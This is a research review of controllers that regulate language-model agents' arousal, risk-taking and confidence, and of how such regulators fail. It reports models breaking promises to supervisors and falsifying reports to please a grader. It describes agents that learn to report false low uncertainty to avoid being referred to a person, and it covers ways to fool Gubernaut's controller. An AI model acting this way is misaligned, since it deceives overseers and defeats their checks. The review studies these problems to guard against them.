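*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) notes that different tasks work best at different temperatures, although most applications use a single one. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (2026) describes methods that set the temperature from context, such as whether the user is chatting casually or asking a factual question. A controller could reasonably set temperature this way to vary the wording of replies. When an agent is stuck, however, the controller should ask for several distinct plans and randomize the choice between them.

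### Gubernaut's arousal level

Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, presents a controller meant to keep a language model calm when a user insults, flatters or pressures it. Each turn has four steps:

1. A small language model reads the user's message and scores its intensity from 0 to 1 and its valence from −1 (hostile) to +1 (friendly).
2. Fixed code uses these scores to update an arousal level.
3. The code selects one of a few written instructions and a limit on temperature.
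4. The main model reads the message and the instruction, and writes the reply.

Like the System M of Dupoux and colleagues, the controller receives a few numbers instead of raw input. Its main rule is

arousal ← arousal + g × intensity × hostility − d

Hostility is the size of the valence score when that score is negative, and 0 otherwise. Arousal stays between 0 and 1, and the constants g and d set how fast it rises and falls. Sharma has not published their values.

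The following example therefore uses invented constants: g = 0.5, d = 0.1, and a threshold of 0.4 for the calming instruction. It leaves out a step that rescales the controller's state.

| Turn | Message | Intensity | Valence | Arousal | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rude complaint | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.05 | Default |
| 2 | Insult | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.27 | Default |
| 3 | Different insult | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.49 | Respond to the evidence and don't mirror hostility |
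| 4 | Heartfelt apology | 0.7 | +0.6 | 0.39 | The tension is over, so engage afresh |
| 5 | Friendly question | 0.3 | +0.5 | 0.29 | The tension is over, so engage afresh |

The two insults have identical scores, but only the second triggers the calming instruction, because arousal has built up. A single extremely hostile message would trigger it at once through a separate rule. Another rule detects repetition and triggers an instruction to try a new angle.

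Arousal decays by a constant amount, so with these numbers it can't rise unless intensity × hostility is above 0.2. A user could be slightly unpleasant for hours without raising it. The stress level of Zaidan and colleagues' drone decays in proportion to its current value, so a weak but lasting trigger does raise it.

The first version of Gubernaut responded to intensity but not valence. Apologies can be intense, so arousal kept rising when the user apologised. In the example, it would have jumped from 0.49 to 0.74 on turn 4. After Sharma corrected this, arousal fell but the main model's replies stayed defensive, so the controller now announces that the tension is over. At first it sometimes did this in the middle of an attack, so Sharma restricted the announcement to messages without negative valence.

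### Calmer than what?

Sharma tested Gubernaut on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 17 single messages, most of them provocative, and took part in five scripted ten-turn conversations, with and without the controller. The same four models then rated every reply from 1 (calm) to 5 (highly reactive), which gave 16 combinations of writer and judge. The table shows the results for the single messages.

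| Model that wrote the replies | Average fall in reactivity | Judges that found a significant fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.48 | 4 of 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.10 | 1 of 4 |

Replies were calmer with the controller in 15 of the 16 combinations, and the difference was significant in 13. Sharma had set a standard in advance that all 16 should favour the controller, and reports that the results did not meet that standard. The exception was a negligible difference of −0.04 when Gemini judged GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had little room to improve. During attacks in two of the scripted conversations, it averaged about 1.4 to 1.5 without the controller, while Gemini averaged about 3.7.

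In those two conversations, the user attacked for four turns and then apologised. Arousal rose during the attack and fell afterwards with all four models, and Sharma treats this recovery as the clearest sign that the controller does more than a fixed instruction could. But the rule guarantees that arousal falls once messages stop being hostile, so the recovery mainly confirms that the small model recognised the apologies. It is weaker evidence about the replies. With the controller on, Gemini's replies already averaged 1.00 during the attack, the calmest possible rating, so they could not be rated calmer afterwards.

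The most important missing comparison is with a model given a fixed instruction to stay calm. Sharma plans to run it and predicts that such a model will either fail to stay calm during a long attack or stay cold after an apology. That may happen, but a language model normally reads the whole conversation, so it can respond when an attack ends even if its instruction doesn't change.

During development, a bug stopped valence from reaching the controller, so arousal stayed at zero and the calming instruction never appeared. The system still passed that stage of testing. Sharma attributes this to the rest of the package, which includes a calm default instruction, a lower temperature and a document describing the agent's values. The model without the controller had only a plain assistant prompt, so these fixed features could account for some of the later improvement.

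The temperature limit probably contributed little. Sharma notes that GPT-5.5 rejects temperature settings, so the controller could act on that model only through instructions. According to *How to Migrate to Claude Opus 4.8 (5 Things That Broke)*, a developer's newsletter, Opus 4.8 rejects them too. If so, the limit contributed nothing to Opus 4.8's improvement of 0.61.

Because the controller receives only numbers, an attacker can't give it written orders. Sharma calls this immunity to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model will read. He has not yet tested the claim against an attacker. The small model that produces the scores still reads the user's text and can misjudge it. If a manipulative message sounds warm and gets a valence of +0.3, its hostility counts as 0 and arousal falls. The main model also reads the message and could be persuaded not to follow its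 instruction. Testing both weak points would require attacks designed to defeat the controller, not just to provoke the model.

The test also measured tone rather than actions. An agent can calmly delete the wrong database or agree to a fraudulent payment. To regulate actions, the arousal level would have to control something like tool permissions or the threshold for asking a person, and the test would have to count harmful actions.

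In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe comes closer to testing choices. The controller has six linked thermostats and describes their state to the language model without telling the model what to do. In repeated games of the prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose whether to cooperate, agents with the controller cooperated more with some opponents than with others. Gerpe leaves open whether they earned more, whether a simpler design would have worked, and whether the wording of the descriptions caused the effect.

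### Hormones for stopping and for tone

*S-AI-Recursive* (Slaoui, 2026) uses two invented hormones to decide when a system should stop working on a problem. Clarifine rises as the answer becomes more certain, and Confusionin stays high while the answer remains uncertain. The system keeps revising its answer until the answer has nearly stopped changing, Clarifine is at least 0.5, and Confusionin is at most 0.3. If these conditions are never all met, the process ends at a fixed limit.

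Slaoui tested the rule on simulations, mazes and Sudoku puzzles, using conventional solving algorithms, not a language model. On 80 mazes, the rule cut the average number of steps from 20 to 11.3, and the algorithm still solved every maze. In a harder test, Slaoui froze the Sudoku solver at random moments, so its answer stopped changing before it was correct.

| Chance of a freeze | Stop when the answer stops changing | Stop when uncertainty is low | Stop by hormones |
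|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% solved | 100% solved | 100% solved |
| 10% | 7% | 97% | 97% |
| 20% | 0% | 93% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 73% | 73% |

Measuring uncertainty clearly helped, but a plain threshold on it worked as well as the hormones. The hormones also created a problem, because Slaoui's original rule for stopping early required Clarifine to reach 0.7, and Clarifine's equations keep it from settling above about 0.55. In 4,000 simulated runs with that threshold, the rule never stopped the process early.

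Reda and El-Metwally (2026), in *A Hormone-Inspired Emotion Layer for Transformer Language Models (HELT)*, put the regulator inside the model, so only developers who can change their model's internal activity could use it. They added a trained layer to T5-small, a language model with about 60 million parameters. The layer takes a message, estimates six "hormones", including dopamine, serotonin and cortisol, and uses them to scale the signals the model uses to generate its reply. If the layer's strength is 0.3 and its output for one signal is 0.5, that signal grows by 15%.

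The training data consisted of 150 short exchanges in five tones, and the researchers assigned each tone a fixed hormone profile. Rude messages, for example, had cortisol at 0.95 and dopamine at 0.05. The layer's estimates were close to these targets 85.5% of the time, so it could recognise the tones, but this doesn't show that the profiles match human biology. The 85.5% figure may also be too high, because the researchers expanded the examples tenfold before setting some aside for validation, so versions of the same exchange probably appeared in both the training and validation sets.

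Human raters compared the new model's replies to 50 prompts with those of a "vanilla" T5, and preferred the new model's 77% of the time. If the vanilla T5 wasn't trained on the 150 exchanges, the preference could come from that training and not from the hormones. The layer also treats every message separately, so, unlike in Gubernaut, nothing builds up over a conversation.

HELT and Gubernaut push the model in opposite directions when a user is hostile. Gubernaut uses its arousal variable to select an instruction to stay calm, whereas HELT's high cortisol and adrenaline accompany replies such as "EXCUSE ME?! Don't yell at me!" When messages were rude, most raters preferred HELT's replies to the ordinary model's, but Reda and El-Metwally warn that such replies could escalate a conflict. They recommend filtering out harmful messages before they affect the simulated stress hormones.

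## Do language models contain an internal risk or caution signal that can be adjusted?

Activation steering changes a language model's internal activity by adding a fixed list of numbers to it while the model runs, which is a simpler method than HELT's. Researchers have used it to make models take more or less risk in a particular gamble, but they have not found a signal that sets a model's general tolerance for risk. They have better evidence for an internal confidence signal that affects whether a model answers a question or declines.

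### Building and adding a steering vector

At each token, a language model passes a list of numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. To build a steering vector, researchers record these numbers under two contrasting conditions, average each set of recordings, and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose the list has only three numbers, whose averages are (2, 5, 1) for text about taking risks and (1, 5, 3) for text about caution. Subtracting the second set from the first gives the steering vector, (1, 0, −2). Adding half of this vector to an activity of (4, 3, 2) gives (4.5, 3, 1), and subtracting half gives (3.5, 3, 3). The weights stay the same, so the method works on a frozen model, but like HELT, it requires access to the model's internals.

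A steering vector resembles a neuromodulator because it influences much of the later computation without specifying an answer. Researchers often add the same vector at every token and adjust only its strength. Its effect can also depend on what the network is already doing, as a neuromodulator's does. But a steering vector contains thousands of numbers, so adding one is more like giving each cell its own dose than releasing one chemical everywhere.

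A large enough push in any direction can change a model's choices. If a "risk" vector makes a model gamble 10 percentage points more often, and random vectors of the same size do too, the increase isn't evidence that the vector represents risk. Even matching the vectors' size may not make the comparison fair, because some directions disturb a model's output more than others. In the main experiments of *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) therefore rescaled random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the vector under study.

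Steering also works better for some behaviours than for others. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in one model. Steering was more reliable when the two sets of contrasting examples differed in a consistent direction and overlapped little along it. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours in another model and found that the size of the difference between the two sets did not predict success. These findings are compatible because overlap depends on the spread within each set as well as the distance between them. For example, two sets that are 4 units apart overlap heavily if each has a spread of 8 units, but hardly at all if each has a spread of 1.

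In Bas and Novak's tests, strengthening a steering vector usually made the intended trait more pronounced up to a moderate strength, after which the trait faded. The answers became steadily less coherent as the strength increased. A controller that kept strengthening a caution vector could therefore degrade an agent's work without making it more cautious.

### Nine ways to build a risk direction

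Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of building a risk vector in four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They tested the vectors on two gambling tasks:

- In the card task, the model chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over. It knows how many are loss cards, what each winning card pays and what a loss costs.
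- In the balloon task, the model chooses how many times to pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the money is lost.

The models also answered two questionnaires, one about personality and one about their willingness to do 30 risky things. The researchers built some vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people, some from personality profiles that never mention risk, and some from instructions like "flip as many cards as possible". They built others from the model's own choices, comparing its activity in rounds where it favoured many cards or pumps with rounds where it favoured few.

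The table gives the median effect of each kind of vector, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 standard deviations to count. Each combination consists of one method, one model and one task.

| Source of the vector | Combinations in which choices changed | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
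| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality, 33.4 on risk |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors built from descriptions and personality profiles changed the models' answers about themselves but did not reliably change their choices in any of the 40 combinations. Making the vectors up to eight times stronger did not help on average. At high strengths, some "risk-seeking" vectors made one model more cautious in the card task.

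These failures don't prove that the models lack a general risk signal. Even at eight times the normal strength, a vector built from descriptions of thrill-seekers changed choices only 7% as much as the same descriptions did when used as a prompt, so the vector captured little of their influence.

The vectors built from a model's own choices strongly affected the task they came from but kept only 7% of that effect on the other task. For example, one method's card vector changed the log-odds of turning over more than half the cards by 0.85, enough to raise a probability from 40% to 61%. On the balloon task, it changed the log-odds of a high number of pumps by only 0.12, enough to go from 48.5% to 51.5%. A vector that captured a general tolerance for risk should have affected both tasks.

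Even within one task, these vectors may represent the odds rather than tolerance for risk, because a model probably turns over more cards when the odds are good. Adding the vector could therefore make the model overestimate its odds in a bad round, so it would take more risk without becoming more tolerant of risk. Separating these possibilities would require comparing rounds with identical odds in which the model chose differently.

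Task instructions looked more promising at first because they changed both choices and questionnaire answers. But when the researchers removed components related to wording, quantities and answer format, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. The instruction to flip as many cards as possible had apparently worked mostly by favouring large quantities. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the same components were removed.

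Kocielnik and colleagues also combined a vector that changed choices with one that changed questionnaire answers. When they reversed the questionnaire vector, answers and choices moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model's answers could therefore indicate more caution while its choices became riskier, so the only way to check a risk regulator is to observe what the agent chooses.

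These results come from fairly small models making single decisions in advance, not from agents working through a long task. Models may also have no single risk setting. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study of people in which measures of risk-taking from different gambling tasks agreed only weakly with one another and with questionnaires.

### Other attempts to steer risk

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025), an earlier study, seemed to find a more general signal. It used a model's preferences in 3,000 choices between gambles to build a vector. Steering the model with this vector changed how often it preferred gambles such as an 80% chance of $4,000 to a sure $3,000. It also changed how risky the model rated 150 real activities, such as bungee jumping and betting on horses. A vector built from words such as "danger" and "safety" had little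 effect on the model's choices.

Zhu and colleagues' result agrees with Kocielnik and colleagues' finding that a model's own choices are the better source for a vector that changes choices. The result is weaker evidence for a general risk signal, because the test gambles resembled those used to build the vector. Steering also worked best at layer 39 for choices and layer 8 for ratings, with a separate vector for each layer. They compared their method with other steering methods, but not with random vectors.

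Steering can at least adjust risk-taking more smoothly than instructions do. In a lottery game described in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), agents normally switched to the risky option when its reward reached about 125. Describing them as "barely risky" had no effect, while "slightly risky" made them switch at a reward of 20 to 25. Steering moved the switching point more gradually, as a regulator must, but this result also comes from a single task.

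*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) tested agents that could use software tools or ask a user for help. At every strength, a vector meant to control how the agent judged risk only reduced the agent's use of tools on its own initiative. This reduction is not evidence of caution, because an agent can do less of everything without weighing risks better.

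Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's activity that has little influence on its choices. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied the difference between losses that exist only on paper and losses that have been settled. People tend to take more risk after paper losses and less after settled ones. Walsh and Barkett found a direction in a small model, Gemma 3 4B, that distinguished the two kinds of loss even in new prompts.

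They then added the direction at several strengths while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. At the lowest strength, pushing towards "settled" raised the average wager by about 7 francs, and pushing towards "paper" raised it by about 12. Opposite pushes should have had opposite effects if the direction controlled wagers.

This is good evidence that a signal can be readable without being useful for control. It is weaker evidence on whether models have a risk signal, because the direction represented the status of a loss rather than willingness to gamble. The models' wagers in ordinary prompts had not followed the human pattern either, so there was little reason to expect that adjusting this direction would produce it.

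### Valence, pain and specificity

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) found a more specific effect using a vector for *valence*, which is how positive or negative something is. They built the vector from passages about states such as contentment and dread. They first had a model write about two "zones" with meaningless names, without steering. They then had it reprocess the text, adding the vector only during the passages about one zone, and switched the vector off before asking which zone the model would continue in.

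In five of seven models, a positive vector made the model more likely to choose that zone, and a negative vector made it less likely. Because the text was identical, the effect must have come from the stored results of earlier computation, which language models reuse as they process a conversation. A steering signal can therefore affect choices after it has ended, as a slow neuromodulator might.

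In control tests, random vectors had much smaller effects than the valence vector in the model examined most closely, and vectors for unrelated contrasts, such as large versus small, had smaller effects in all five models. Asking the model which zone to avoid reversed the valence effect, so the vector did not simply make the model more likely to name the steered zone.

However, valence differs from risk tolerance. When the text described another person's visits, steering changed the model's choice by about the same amount. The vector seems to have changed the value the model assigned to a zone, not its general way of choosing. In one model, the effect was nearly absent early in training and appeared mainly during preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones.

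Ferrara's experiments show that an effect can easily look specific when it isn't. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had earlier identified a direction that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of other states. Adding this direction made models more likely to choose harmful actions, such as deleting a user's photographs, but adding a fear direction of equal size did not.

Ferrara repeated the test with more comparisons. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B could press a button described as bringing relief but deleting the user's files, or a button that did nothing. It pressed the deletion button in 3.5% of trials without steering and in 48.0% when steered with the pain direction. But a sadness direction raised the rate to 39.6%, and a random direction of equal size raised it to 35.6%. Almost three-quarters of the apparent pain effect could therefore come from steering in an arbitrary direction.

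Results from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, depended on the alternative it was offered.

| Harmful button | Other button | Harmful choices with pain direction | Harmful choices with sadness direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises relief but deletes files | Does nothing | 38.4% | 52.0% |
| Promises relief but deletes photographs | Does nothing | 54.0% | 62.1% |
| Harmful, with no promise of relief | Does nothing | 56.2% | 55.9% |
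| Deletes photographs, with no promise of relief | Turns on a desk lamp | 80.2% | 29.2% |

When the other button did nothing, sadness produced at least as many harmful choices as pain, or nearly as many. Pain had a much larger effect when the other button turned on a lamp. With the pain direction, the model chose to delete the files in 67.3% of trials when that button came first and 9.4% when it came second, so part of the effect was a shift towards the first option.

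A direction's name is therefore a poor guide to what it controls. Before using one to regulate caution, a designer would need to compare it with random directions and with related ones, such as fear or sadness, and to vary both the options the model chooses between and their order. Asking the model what a direction represents wouldn't replace these tests. In Ferrara's main experiments, Qwen2.5-32B never named the injected pain direction in 2,880 steered trials, although a simple classifier could distinguish it from sadness almost perfectly using the model's internal activity.

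### Confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether models use confidence to decide when to answer. They gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence from the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

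Its earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the difficulty or wording of a question did. The relationship was roughly

chance of abstaining = 1 / (1 + exp((C − T) / τ))

where C is confidence, T is the threshold and τ is the temperature. For GPT-4o, T was about 77% and τ about 20 percentage points. It would therefore abstain about 73% of the time at a confidence of 57% and 27% of the time at a confidence of 97%.

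To test whether confidence causes this behaviour, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They built a vector from questions it had answered correctly, comparing those where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining with those where it favoured an answer only slightly. When they used the vector to push the model towards low confidence, it abstained 66.5% of the time, compared with 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

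Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as the model answered more questions, which means it got about half of the additional ones right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the high-confidence setting scores better only when a wrong answer loses about 1 point or less.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model used confidence to decide. The 67% figure is less informative than it looks because their measure of confidence included the probability of abstaining, which almost determines whether the model abstains. They also built the vector from the task they tested it on, so it might partly represent a preference for answering over abstaining. A stronger test would be to build the vector from questions with no option to abstain and use it in a different task.

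Even so, the case for a confidence signal is stronger than for a general risk threshold. Several models' confidence, measured before they had the option to abstain, predicted when they would later abstain. The models also abstained more when told to require greater confidence, although Gemma responded well only after the researchers reworded the instruction.

A controller should adjust the risk threshold, T, and leave the model's confidence, C, alone. Confidence is an estimate that researchers can compare with how often the model is right. The threshold should depend on the harm of a mistake, like the threshold for asking a person. If GPT-4o is 80% confident, raising its threshold from 77% to 90% would raise its chance of abstaining from 46% to 62%. Lowering its confidence to 67% instead would have the same effect on that decision, but it would also distort any other decision that uses the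 estimate.

Confidence can't measure every kind of risk, however. An agent may be certain, and right, that a command will delete a database, but it also needs an estimate of the harm to decide whether to run the command.

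## How can a regulator above the policy fail?

A regulator can read the right signal, adjust the right setting and still make an agent more dangerous. The simplest case is an agent that has learned the wrong goal. In the earlier softmax example, raising β from 1 to 5 made the agent choose an option it valued at 1.0 over one it valued at 0.5 in 92% of cases instead of 62%. If the higher-valued option is harmful and the other is safe, the same change makes the agent do harm more often.

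### More decisive about the wrong goal

Lowering β can't bring the share of harmful choices below half. Raising the learning rate doesn't help either if the harmful option earns more reward, because the agent then learns the wrong values sooner.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but the agent learned to run to the right. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so both goals produced the same behaviour. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it. A regulator that made this agent more decisive would make it miss the coin more reliably. A confidence signal might give no warning, since an agent can be confident about the wrong route.

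Unlike β, a penalty on predicted harm can make the agent prefer the safe option, because it adds new information. If the harmful option has a predicted harm of 1 and the safe one 0, the agent prefers the safe option once the weight on predicted harm, λ, exceeds 0.5. This works only if the predictor detects the harm. Correcting the goal during training is the more thorough remedy, for example by including levels where the coin is somewhere else.

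### Dopamine drugs and compulsive gambling

A regulator can push a setting too far even when the goal is sound. The best-documented case comes from people with Parkinson's disease who take dopamine agonists, drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. The drugs help patients move, but some develop impulse-control disorders, such as compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

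A 2010 study by Daniel Weintraub and colleagues examined 3,090 patients. In preliminary results that MDedge reported from a conference, 17% of patients on an agonist had a current impulse-control disorder, compared with 7% of other patients. For gambling alone, the figures were 3.5% and 1.6%. In *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) found a similar difference in Luxembourg, 15.4% against 6.9%.

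Studies that follow patients over time find higher rates. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) estimated that about 46% of patients developed a disorder within five years. This is consistent with the lower figures because disorders come and go. In the ICARUS study, described in *Risk factors for impulse control disorders and related behaviors in Parkinson's disease* (2019), between 26.5% and 29.3% of patients had one at any given time over two years.

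Patients also hide these problems or fail to notice them. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 349 studies. In one, relatives reported compulsive sexual behaviour in 55% of patients, but only 17% of patients reported it themselves.

These studies did not assign treatments at random, so something other than the drugs could explain part of the difference. Parkinson's disease itself is an unlikely explanation, because agonists have a similar effect in people with pituitary tumours. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) found that the odds of a disorder were 2.39 times as high in people who took agonists for these tumours. The increase in gambling alone was not statistically significant.

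One common explanation is that Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons unevenly. Suppose a circuit for movement keeps 20% of its normal dopamine stimulation and a circuit for reward keeps 80%. A drug that adds 60 percentage points to both brings movement to 80% and reward to 140%. No single dose can bring both to 100%. In the OpAL* model, the excess would make benefits count for more than costs, so gambles would look better. An agonist also keeps stimulating receptors after a loss, when dopamine would normally dip, so it may weaken the signal from which a person learns to stop.

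The main remedy is to reduce or stop the drug. Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), an earlier analysis of the same patients, reported that the disorders remained common even when patients had cut their dose by more than half. Doctors probably cut doses most often for patients who already had a disorder, which would keep the rate high in that group. The evidence on dose is also mixed, since many of the studies in Wolfschlag and colleagues' review found no effect of dose.

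Reducing or stopping the drugs has drawbacks too. According to *Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* (2025), lower doses often make movement worse, and *Advances in the Therapeutic Use of Non-Ergot Dopamine Agonists* (2023) lists a withdrawal syndrome among the drugs' long-term problems.

Designers of an artificial agent can adjust each part of the system separately, which doctors cannot do. They can also put upper and lower limits on every setting, since too much caution made MC-PPO stop moving. The patients' under-reporting is another reason to judge an agent by its behavior rather than its own account.

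### Corrections that arrive late

A regulator can also overshoot because its information is out of date. Suppose it tries to hold the number of risky actions an agent takes each hour at a target, and a disturbance pushes the number 8 above that target. Every hour the regulator corrects a fraction k of the deviation, but its measurement is one hour old:

new deviation = current deviation − k × previous hour's deviation

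The table compares this with a regulator that has no delay. Negative numbers mean the agent is taking fewer risks than intended.

| Hour | No delay, k = 1 | One-hour delay, k = 1 | One-hour delay, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | −8 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | −8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.9 |

A correction with k = 1 works perfectly when there is no delay, but with the delay it makes the agent swing between recklessness and excessive caution forever. If k is above 1, the swings grow. Longer delays require smaller corrections. When the measurement is ten hours old, the swings die away only if k is below about 0.15.

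Instead of correcting gently, a regulator can act on a forecast. This can remove the delay in correction, but a wrong forecast can create a new error. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, discuss an experiment in which animals received a cue before a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal.

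A regulator's past can affect its present settings even when nothing oscillates. In *When Regulation Has Memory*, Ziegler (2026) simulated an agent whose regulator adjusted a gain (how strongly it stabilised the agent) to keep internal uncertainty at a target. Ziegler raised the target steadily from 0.15 to 0.45 and then lowered it again, without a reset in between. At the same target, the gain was usually lower while the target was falling than while it was rising. This dependence on the path, called hysteresis, appeared clearly in eight of the nine combinations of disturbance and starting gain that Ziegler tested.

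Ziegler's regulator adds each new error to its existing gain, so the gain is partly a running total of past errors. This rule produces some hysteresis whenever the target moves faster than the regulator can settle. Ziegler didn't vary how fast the target moved. Holding the target still halfway through each journey would show whether the difference between the two gains lasts.

Ziegler also compared regulating before each disturbance with regulating after it. Regulating first needed less gain on average in all nine combinations, but the average difference was never more than 0.007 on a scale that runs to 1. Part of the advantage is built into the model, because regulating first also weakens the incoming disturbance. The agent had no task to perform, so the simulation can't show whether either difference would matter in practice.

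Ziegler's suggestion to judge an agent by how much regulation it needs, as well as by how stable it looks, is still a good one. Two agents may behave equally well even though one depends on much stronger correction, just as allostatic load can build up unnoticed. Engineers can record the regulator's settings alongside the agent's actions and reset those settings between unrelated tasks.

### Learning to satisfy the sensors

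A policy that trains under a regulator can learn to produce readings that the regulator accepts. Suppose an agent must ask a person for help whenever it reports more than a 4% chance of being wrong. If training rewards it for finishing tasks and each interruption reduces that reward, the agent gets more reward by always reporting 3%. It can learn to do this without intending to deceive, because training strengthens outputs that are followed by more reward.

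Højmark and colleagues studied the closely related problem of whether language models learn to pursue whatever the grader rewards, where the grader is the automated process that scores their answers during training. Good behaviour alone can't show whether a model has learned this, because if the grader rewards honesty, a model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score will both be honest.

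The researchers therefore changed what the models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that stated the reverse. They avoided putting these claims in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or recognise that it was being tested.

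Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. The researchers repeated this with models from an early and a late stage of the reinforcement learning that produced a version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
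|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In 14 coding tests involving harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, later models increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or leadership. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership. This makes it less likely that later models had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

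The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and the increase was weaker and less certain in two of the four main coding tests. It also concerns a grader that scores answers during training, not a regulator that adjusts settings while an agent runs. But if a regulator's sensor readings affected the policy's reward, they would create a similar incentive.

Adding training cases in which the two goals conflict is the usual remedy for a wrong goal, but it may not work here, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those cases too. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their test during training and treating a sudden rise in sensitivity to the grader as a warning, although they have not yet shown that this would catch problems in time. Keeping the regulator out of training and adding it once the weights are frozen is a more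 direct protection. Where that is impossible, its sensors should measure things directly, such as which files have disappeared, instead of relying on the policy's reports.

This problem also affects the choice between a fixed and a learned regulator. A fixed regulator, like the fixed System M, is easier to audit, but a policy that is still learning can gradually find the regulator's blind spots. A learned regulator could close those gaps, but it needs its own score. If designers reward it for fewer alarms, it can score well by ignoring its sensors. If the regulator and the policy keep adjusting to each other, they can also oscillate like the delayed loop.

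For a frozen policy, the fixed regulator looks better because the policy's weights can no longer adapt to it. Some risk remains because an agent can still learn which reports lead to interruptions within a long conversation. For a policy that is still training, a reasonable compromise is to keep the regulator fixed between audits and let people revise it when they find a gap.

### Who chooses the target?

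Every regulator that corrects deviations needs a set-point, the level it tries to maintain. Keramati and Gutkin offer a precise account of how an animal could learn to defend one. They define *drive* as a measure of how far the body is from its set-points for things like glucose and temperature. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

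Suppose there is one quantity, energy, with a set-point of 10 and a current level of 4. Drive is the square of the distance between them, and each meal adds 3 units.

| Meal | Energy after the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Second | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal becomes less rewarding and then unpleasant, so the animal stops eating without a separate rule. The animal also avoids risk, because at the start a sure 3 units earns a reward of 27, while an even chance of 0 or 6 units earns 18 on average.

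Keramati and Gutkin proved that maximising this reward is the same as minimising deviations from the set-point, as long as the animal discounts the future. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where a path starts and ends. An animal with a drive of 36 would earn 36 by going straight to its set-point, but also by first letting its drive rise to 100 and then returning (−64 + 100 = 36). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the detour earns only −64 + 90 = 26, so the animal takes the direct route.

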